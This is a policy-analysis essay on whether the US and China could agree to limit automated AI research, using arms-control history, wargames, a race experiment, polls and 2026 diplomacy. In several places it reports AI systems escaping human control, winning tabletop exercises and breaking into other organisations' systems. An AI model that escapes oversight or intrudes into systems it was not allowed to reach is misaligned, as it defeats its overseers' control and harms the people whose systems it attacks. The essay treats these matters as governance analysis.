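Fear alone was not enough to secure a limit. Americans were terrified of atomic war in 1946, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Fear does seem to have helped in 1963, when fallout and the Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to accept a partial test ban.

Parity helps to explain why SALT took place when it did. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, describes a rough balance in 1972, with the Soviet Union having more missiles and the United States better ones. But under that same balance, the two countries limited missile defences and not MIRVs. The outcome seems to have depended on whether one side had a valuable lead in the particular weapon under discussion.

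Easy detection seems necessary for a limit to last, but not sufficient. Both lasting treaties covered activities that outsiders could observe, and the treaty without effective checks failed. But the United States did not want to give up tests of hydrogen bombs and MIRVs, even though those were visible too. The limits that lasted also required the leader to give up little, because it could still use underground tests and MIRVs as substitutes.

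Automated AI research therefore looks like a poor candidate for a limit, because it could be extremely valuable and cheating would be hard to detect. A capability ceiling or a short waiting period might be easier to agree on than a ban, because the leader would give up less. As with the test ban, however, such an agreement could address the least important part of the problem.

Six cases are too few to establish any of this with much confidence. If they were a random sample and two counted as successes, the standard 95% range for the true success rate would run from about 4% to 78%. The cases are also neither random nor independent. The same two countries appear in all six, Kissinger helped negotiate the limit on missile defences and prevent the one on MIRVs, and historians write more about dramatic proposals than about weapons that nobody tried to limit. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the nuclear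 negotiations of the 1940s as a single observation, and recommend studying how people reached their decisions instead of relying on the outcome.

The Baruch Plan can suggest different lessons for AI. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) takes it as a reason to prefer partial, targeted limits. *Cold War to Code War* (ControlAI) concludes that governments resist giving up sovereignty, so an AI agreement should make it politically easier for them to do so. Both readings are reasonable, and past cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims than for choosing between them. The ABM Treaty shows that bitter rivals can give up the pursuit of a possible first-mover advantage, and the failure to ban MIRVs shows that states can reject a limit even when they could verify it.

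### How far AI resembles these weapons

A nuclear weapon stays under its owner's control unless someone steals or mishandles it. The danger in a nuclear race therefore comes mainly from the other side's weapons, and a state usually feels safer with more of its own. An automated research programme, by contrast, might escape the control of the state that built it. If governments believe this, they have a reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin did not have, and the Cold War record makes an AI agreement look less likely than it is.

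In 1942, American physicists briefly worried that a hydrogen bomb could destroy everyone, because Edward Teller's first rough calculations suggested it might ignite light elements in the Earth's crust. Galison and Bernstein report that better calculations removed the worry by that summer. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI system, so governments may go on disagreeing about the danger for years.

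Biological weapons are a better comparison because germs can spread to the people who made them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme. Leaders may tolerate a technology that kills some of their own citizens if they do not expect it to threaten the state or themselves. An AI accident of similar size might not deter them either.

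The strongest reason to think that an AI agreement would be harder is that violations would be harder to detect. A nuclear test shakes the ground or leaves traces in the air, and a missile can be seen in flight, but an experiment in a data centre leaves no such evidence. Chips are somewhat like uranium, since states can count them, but uranium is useful mainly for reactors and bombs, while businesses all over the world use AI chips. Private companies, rather than governments, also do most of the research.

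Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, so two rivals can stop at a rough balance, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Nor has AI had an event like Hiroshima to make the danger plain to everyone. In 2021 they thought it would help that today's great powers were less hostile than those of the 1940s and knew more about each other. Export controls and mutual suspicion have since reduced that advantage, though American and Chinese officials still talk to each other about AI risk.

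The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also depended on a technical solution that did not exist. Its scientists hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in other isotopes, so that the fuel would work in a power plant but not readily in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the plan became public, and it never became a reliable safeguard. A chip that could serve ordinary customers but not run AI research would be just as convenient, but negotiators would be unwise to rely on one before engineers have shown that it works.

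## Wargames, experiments and opinion surveys

There is no known case of two governments negotiating a limit on automated AI research, and the Cold War cases involve other technologies. Researchers have therefore run wargames and experiments in which people play competing governments and companies, sometimes for money, and pollsters have asked voters what they would give up for slower AI. The players tend to race. Most voters polled want AI to slow down, but they are less sure when the question mentions China.

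### Playing governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race. It usually has four teams, which play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet and Baidu. The people who run the game have drawn lessons from 43 sessions, which took almost 200 hours in total over four years.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies usually start racing each other, and that they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying an AI that would transform the world. Katzke and Futerman predicted the same danger from theory.

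This makes the prediction a little more credible, but the game may encourage such attacks. If players believe that the first transformative AI will decide the outcome, a team that is behind has little to lose by attacking. Attacks in the game also cause no real casualties, and players who know that the session is nearly over don't have to live with the consequences. The lessons also come from facilitators reflecting on sessions they ran themselves. They show that intelligent people find a race or an attack plausible, but not how likely either is in reality.

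The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about companies automating AI research, offers outside groups a tabletop exercise, according to its *About Us* page. One player took part in two sessions with opposite results. In one, the American government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humanity won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected their real counterparts to, and the AI systems won easily. The player thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

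These results fit the two-state model, in which one frightened government can't secure mutual restraint if its rival remains confident. They also suggest that the leader's fear matters more than the follower's. But there were only two sessions, and chance may have decided their outcomes, because the person playing the AI draws its goals from a range that includes harmful and harmless ones. The successful pause also depended on giving the American players a role that favoured pausing, so it is weak evidence of whether a real government would want to pause.

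*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes "Day After AGI", a series of RAND exercises that present each group of players with a security crisis caused by advanced AI. All the players act as senior American officials who advise the president on national security. RAND says they discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total, or about 13 players per session.

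*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players' responses depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. This weakens the argument that an accident would push rivals towards a limit. If American officials mistook a loss of control of an AI for a Chinese attack, they would probably respond to China first. The exercise can't show how Beijing would react, because nobody played the Chinese government. The two-hour sessions were also far too short for players to negotiate anything as complicated as inspections.

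### An AI race with money at stake

An experiment can measure choices more precisely than a wargame, but it has to simplify the race much more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half.

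Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When an Unsafe player faced a Safe one, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

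Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the game. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced half that risk. The risk applied only to players who won or tied. The table gives a rough calculation of a player's average earnings over nine rounds if neither player ever changes their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
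|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice and both do better if they choose Safe. A player should choose Safe if the chance that the rival will do so is above about 68% when the maximum risk is 60%, or above about 3% when it is 90%. By these payoffs, people should have chosen Safe far more often at 90% than at 60%.

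Players often chose Unsafe even when the risk was 90%. The main comparison Fernández Domingos and Han had planned was between the 60% and 90% groups, and they found no significant difference. Players took more risks in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation. Players' appetite for risk, measured separately by having them choose among gambles, didn't predict their choices in the race either.

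One possible explanation is that players could win by choosing Unsafe only briefly. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe in one of the nine rounds wins the race by half a step. That round carries only a 10% risk even when the maximum risk is 90%, so the player can expect about 99 points, or about 103 when the maximum is 60%. Staying Safe throughout earns 59. The gain is smaller if the rival copies the move and catches up, but the incentive to try it is almost the same in both groups.

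A government could reason in the same way about a breakout. It might be terrified of spending years in an unrestricted race and still think that three months of secret automated research would be fairly safe and give it a permanent lead. Fear would deter it only if it thought even a short breach was dangerous.

Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, so a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 70%. But some of this pattern may reflect pairs in which both people liked Unsafe, rather than players responding to each other. In a model that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

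The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but the effect wasn't significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again when ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they had not planned these comparisons in advance.

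The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to choose Unsafe, because a player who was certain to lose couldn't suffer a setback and earned more from Unsafe in every round. A follower in a real race would have no such protection if it lost control of its AI. One player's setback also couldn't hurt the other, whereas a loss of control could harm both states. The experiment is therefore closer to a race between companies that risk only their own money than to a race between states.

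The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. About 44% of those in the analysis were South African and 11% were Polish. Participants could lose only what they had earned in the game. People responsible for a country might be more careful, or might care much more about winning.

Each player could see the rival's last move, its progress and how much risk it had built up. Many still chose Unsafe, even though this was better information than inspectors could get from a data centre. However, the players had no agreement to keep and no way to punish a rival except by choosing Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments. Their results therefore show how people race without a limit, but give little evidence of whether they would comply with one.

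The researchers also ran a computer simulation in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most successful strategy was always choosing Unsafe. At 60%, it was starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival's previous move, and at 90%, starting with Safe and then copying. In the simulation, a high enough risk led to restraint, but the players enforced it by retaliating. A state couldn't retaliate if it had already lost to a rival with a decisive advantage.

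### American opinion on slowing down

From September 24 to 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

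In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans published on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Voters who mainly fear what China would do with AI may want the United States to hurry rather than limit automated research.

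Support for stronger limits depends on the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety reports that in a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a year later, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

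Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports even broader support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published just over a week later, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. People often agree with a proposal when a pollster describes it, so the 68% probably includes many who would be content with a slowdown. In both polls, few people wanted AI to develop at full speed.

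### When the question mentions China

Voters' answers are less consistent when they have to weigh safety against the American lead. In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between the two. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them. In 2024 TIME reported on a poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing China.

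A Politico poll in September 2026 found less support for restraint. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down to reduce the risk if that might mean falling behind. President Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

The difference between the two polls could come from their wording, because people may imagine that companies can follow stricter rules without losing much speed. It could also come from their timing, since by mid-September Amodei had called for pacing and the idea had become a political dispute. A better test would ask everyone the same question about a limit but tell a random half that China would carry on, because comparing separate polls can't isolate the effect of that information. According to the summary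 of an older survey by America's New Majority Project, the threat of China taking the lead can soften support for restrictions, although only a minority favored rapid development.

Many Americans want both AI safety and American leadership in AI. In an earlier Change Research poll, in March 2025, a majority favoured stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competition with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking, but from a poll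 commissioned by a campaign for artists whose work AI threatens.

Public support for US leadership in AI looks stronger or weaker depending on which survey answers count as support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on 2,000 respondents, calls the public's support for leading "a resounding yes". In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said leading the world in AI was very or extremely important and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Counting both groups gives 77% support, although a majority did not consider leadership very or extremely important.

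Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although the United States is in fact ahead. The rest thought they were about equal or weren't sure. A voter who thinks the United States is already behind may see a slowdown as giving up, while one who knows about its lead in models and chips may think the country has room to slow down. Learning the facts might therefore make some Americans more willing to accept a limit, though it could also make others keener to protect the lead.

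These questions about China mainly ask whether the United States should hold back even if China gets ahead. An international limit should be easier to support because it would restrict China too. A University of Maryland survey provides a closer test of support for such a limit, although it covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents read arguments for and against a ban, including that giving up these weapons could give enemies an advantage. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning their development, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%), but overall support had fallen from 81% in 2024.

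This suggests that people who fear falling behind may still support a treaty if it binds everyone and has an enforcer. That support may not carry over fully to limits on automated research, which promises medical and economic benefits that killer robots do not. But agreement between the political parties would help, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

These surveys polled only Americans, so they don't measure Chinese support for an agreement. Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, so even a reliable poll of their citizens would be weaker evidence of what Beijing might sign than an American poll is for Washington. American opinion doesn't determine policy either. While 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, President Trump opposed slowing it down because China might gain an advantage.

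## What the American and Chinese governments have said and done

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had announced a limit on automated AI research. Their leaders had met three times in seven months, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Official statements are weak evidence of what either government would sign, because a government may sound cautious in order to reassure its rival, or sound determined in order to discourage it. Actions are stronger evidence, especially when a government has to give something up to take them.

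### Why American officials say they cannot pause

In September 2026, while AI company leaders were asking for restraint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why the government would not impose it. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reported Johnson's remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, written for the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party.

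The wording of Bessent's argument fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. His stated reason for not pausing is that China won't, which leaves open the possibility that the United States could pause if China did. In the two-state model's stag hunt, a state should automate if it thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to hold back, and Bessent apparently puts that chance close to zero.

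Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter is about how bad losing would be. In the model, a heavier loss greatly raises the trust a state needs before it holds back. A government that thinks like Bessent might therefore accept a limit, but only with strong evidence that China was keeping to it.

Johnson's argument applies only to a moratorium that China ignores. If both countries stopped at the same time, the United States would not obviously lose its edge, and might even keep it longer. The same is true of President Trump's argument. According to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), he has resisted calls to slow down because that would help China catch up. This is a good objection to a large slowdown by one country, but we can't infer from it what either politician would think of a limit that both countries kept.

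### Preferring the race to a limit

Other remarks by Trump suggest a simpler motive. He told reporters in Ireland in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," ABC News reports in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He also called fears about AI a hoax that month.

A government that believes both of these things may prefer the race to mutual restraint, in which case it is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the situation "deadlock" when both sides have this preference, but one such government is enough to prevent an agreement.

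Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race in which both sides keep control. In the original payoffs, winning is worth 10, being dominated is worth −10 and losing control is worth −100. Such a race is therefore worth 6 to the United States on average, compared with 0 for mutual restraint. It would prefer to race as long as it put the risk of losing control below about 5.7%. If it thought it had only a 60% chance of winning, the threshold would be about 2%, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax would prefer to race in either case.

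Verification can reassure a government like the one Bessent describes, but it would not persuade a government that would refuse the limit even if China were certain to comply. Such a government would accept the limit only if it became more afraid of AI or less confident of winning, or if China offered it something else.

Trump's view may be less fixed than these remarks suggest. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that he expected no guardrails from the summit. Yet the next day the White House announced a dialogue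 with China on AI.

Trump then went back and forth. In early October, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On November 19, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen, he again opposed "globalist regulation" but said that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which summarises reports from Reuters and other agencies, adds that he would not veto reasonable safeguards at home but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value.

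These statements can be reconciled if Trump dislikes international bodies but likes deals with Xi. A limit on automated research could begin as a deal between two countries, so opposing global regulation doesn't rule it out. He may also have been responding to politics at home, since his party had just lost seats in the midterm elections and most Americans wanted AI to slow down. But investors have priced AI companies on the expectation of rapid progress, so a serious limit on research could easily be one of the measures he would consider too expensive.

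| American statement | What it implies about a limit that China also kept |
|---|---|
| Bessent, September: the US can't pause because China won't | Possible, if Washington could be confident that China was complying |
| Johnson, September: a moratorium would lose the edge to China | Unclear, because the argument assumes that China continues |
| Trump, September: "Whoever wins with AI wins" | Unattractive to a country that expects to win |
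| Trump, September: leave AI "exactly where it is" | Unnecessary |
| Trump, November: reasonable safety rules with Xi | Possible, but the rules might not cover research |

Trump alone decides whether the United States signs anything, and his preferences are the hardest of the three to determine. In autumn 2026 the American government imposed no limit on the speed or automation of AI research, which is at least consistent with his September statements.

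### The White House Accord

The US government asked the companies for promises. On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

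1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

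The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of this restricts how fast a company may improve its models or how much of that work it may give to AI. A company could fully automate its research and still comply, as long as it had the controls and someone audited them.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had called for pacing earlier that month, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

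A news report that day cast some doubt on whether companies can police themselves. Basu notes that while OpenAI was presenting new products, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. The third layer could be useful here, because an outside auditor might have taken those concerns more seriously. But a company that ignored the auditor would apparently face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

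The accord could still help with a later limit. Outside auditors would learn how companies run their research, and foreign inspectors would need some of the same records. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. However, the accord covers only American companies, so it is poor evidence of whether Washington would accept a joint limit with China.

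In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the federal cybersecurity agency, working with the National Security Agency, published guidance that bears more directly on the dangers of automated research. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) describes ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test highly capable agents. The practices are meant for agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, as an automated researcher would. Parts of the government therefore take the danger more seriously than Trump's talk of a hoax suggests, but these practices are also voluntary.

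### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

Xi sounds more worried than Trump. In Washington in September, he said that China and the United States have the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". He used almost the same words in Shenzhen. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that speakers at the UN Security Council, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had used similar language the day before the Washington summit.

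Xi's phrase is much vaguer than the red line on self-improvement that Bengio and other scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. It could mean the same thing, but it could also describe a fully automated laboratory that a person can switch off. A government that wanted to sound responsible without giving anything up would probably choose a phrase like this.

In November, an essay on global AI governance in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

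The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay is evidence that some Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. But the essay didn't call for slowing down. Readers could conclude that China should cooperate with the United States, or that it should build safer AI before the Americans build something dangerous.

Chinese companies have been open about wanting AI that improves itself. At Alibaba's Apsara Conference in September 2025, the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence whose last stage is AI that learns and improves by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar plans. The Chinese government has a good deal of power over Alibaba and doesn't seem to have objected, though a company's ambitions are not government policy.

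### The charge that a slowdown would contain China

Chinese officials and commentators are much more hostile when Americans propose a slowdown. Asked about the idea in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only make it harder to govern AI well, and that all sides should promote AI's "open and inclusive" development. The commerce ministry had taken Amodei's essay as proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony.

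Qi's article in the Global Times makes the fullest case for this view. The Chinese experts in it argue that Amodei and Johnson only appear to disagree, because both want to preserve the American lead even though one wants to slow down and the other to press ahead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a company that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, but predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called talk of runaway AI a story that companies tell to protect their investments.

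The experts are partly right, since Amodei's plan is meant to preserve the American lead and would tighten export controls on China. But Ma's prediction was wrong, since OpenAI paused its largest training run twice and cancelled a release, and Anthropic delayed its next generation of models. Li's explanation also fits badly with the essay published two months later in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. If the Party's own journal carries a warning that AI could escape human control, American companies may be sincere when they warn about the same thing.

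Even a sincere American proposal could leave China worse off. Suppose both states hold back from automated research but the export controls stay in place, so the American advantage in chips keeps growing. Mutual restraint might then be worth −5 to China instead of 0. If China puts the probabilities of losing control at 20% and 25%, it still prefers to keep the agreement, but the trust it needs rises from 20% to 30%. If it puts them at 10% and 15%, automating alone would give it −1, which is worse than 0 but better than −5. China would then want to cheat, so the export controls would have turned its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

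A freeze on automated research in both countries would also appeal to China because it would give China time to build up its chip industry. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, China would be in a stronger position after a freeze of a few years. Bessent, however, thinks that Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If the Chinese government is more optimistic about its chips than he is, it should be keener than the United States on a temporary limit, unless it expects the United States to use the same years to increase its own advantage.

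China's chip purchases also suggest that Beijing doesn't think the race is about to end. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best American AI chip that China can buy with a licence, because Chinese companies were trying to build their own supply. Before the September summit, Stan (2026) had also reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips weren't selling. A government that expected automated research to decide the race within a year would presumably want every H200 it could get, but Beijing seems to care more about long-term independence. The evidence is indirect, though, and China may just be holding out for better chips. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington.

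### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

The two governments made one relevant agreement before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was easy to accept because neither leader wanted a machine to make that decision, so neither gave up anything useful. They didn't agree on a way to check compliance.

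AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Stan, Trump and Xi discussed guardrails but signed nothing. Fudan University (2026), a Chinese university with an institute for AI governance, thought the visit helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before the September summit and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry then said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first in Trump's second term, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024.

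Bessent and He also run the trade negotiations. This could be useful, because they could in principle trade chip controls for restraint in research. It could also mean that AI safety becomes another thing to bargain over, like soybeans and tariffs, and that neither side sends people who understand how an AI lab works.

The White House published the results late on September 25. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for communicating about incidents. It wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other.

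Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, so the American government could have learned about it from the news before it had anything to report to Beijing. Officials might also have decided that an attack on a private company wasn't a matter of national security. To be useful in such a case, the channel would need rules that make companies report to their governments quickly, and a low enough threshold for telling the other side.

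A working channel could still make a limit more likely, because it would let a frightened government privately share its evidence with its rival. It would work less well if a government was embarrassed by its accidents or wanted to hide how capable its models were. Neither government would know whether the other was reporting everything.

### What each government wrote down

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September summit overlaps with the American one but emphasises different things. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries can continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xi also said that they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", presumably a complaint about export controls. According to the ministry, Trump said that AI concerns the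 future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation, which was very different from what he had posted a few hours earlier.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Talks on the risks and benefits of "SI", with a meeting by November | Continued talks on risks and benefits |
| Other AI terms, September | A channel for incidents, and "super intelligence" as the shared name for AI | Joint prevention of misuse, with AI under human control |
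| AI safety, November | Trump: work with Xi on reasonable rules | Closer coordination on security risks, with AI always under human control |
| Military AI, November | Bessent: a human involved in every major military operation | No mention in Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting |
| Automated AI research | No reported term | No reported term |

According to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Chinese accounts mostly still say "AI". The name Super Intelligence Dialogue could mislead readers into thinking the talks are about whether to build AI well beyond human ability. To limit automated AI research, the two governments would also have to agree on precise definitions of research, automation and human involvement.

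### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that lasted an hour. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about trade, American farmers, Iran and the flow of energy through the Strait of Hormuz. With so much else to discuss, the two leaders can't have spent long on AI.

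*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) is the account of the meeting by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI, and Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Neither leader mentions a limit on research.

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its scope inconsistently. In the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then only to major military actions. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a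 small operation. Bessent also insisted that the agreement was unrelated to competition over AI and that American labs had to keep their lead.

That last point probably explains why the two leaders could agree. A rule about human involvement in large military operations doesn't slow down either country's research. Each government also has a selfish reason to follow it, since an AI allowed to start a war may start a different one from what its commanders intended. Automated research is different because people in both countries expect to profit from it.

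BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that, according to Trump, they discussed superintelligence with strong interest but didn't go into what it meant. They might have talked about AI that builds its own successors, but Trump also calls ordinary chatbots superintelligence. News Made Clear notes that the Chinese embassy's account of the meeting contains no specific new rules on AI.

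It is also unclear whether the next session of the dialogue took place in November, the month China had confirmed. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, and the leaders' conversation may have taken its place. If officials did meet quietly, they could have discussed automated research, since "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include it, but there is no public evidence that they did.

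American actions that week were less friendly than American words. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test the détente. Unlike Trump's remarks about reasonable rules, the restrictions also cost the United States money, because American chip companies lose sales. This suggests that Washington currently cares more about holding China back than about getting it to agree to a limit, although it could also be imposing restrictions so that it can trade them away later.

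### A first step or a substitute

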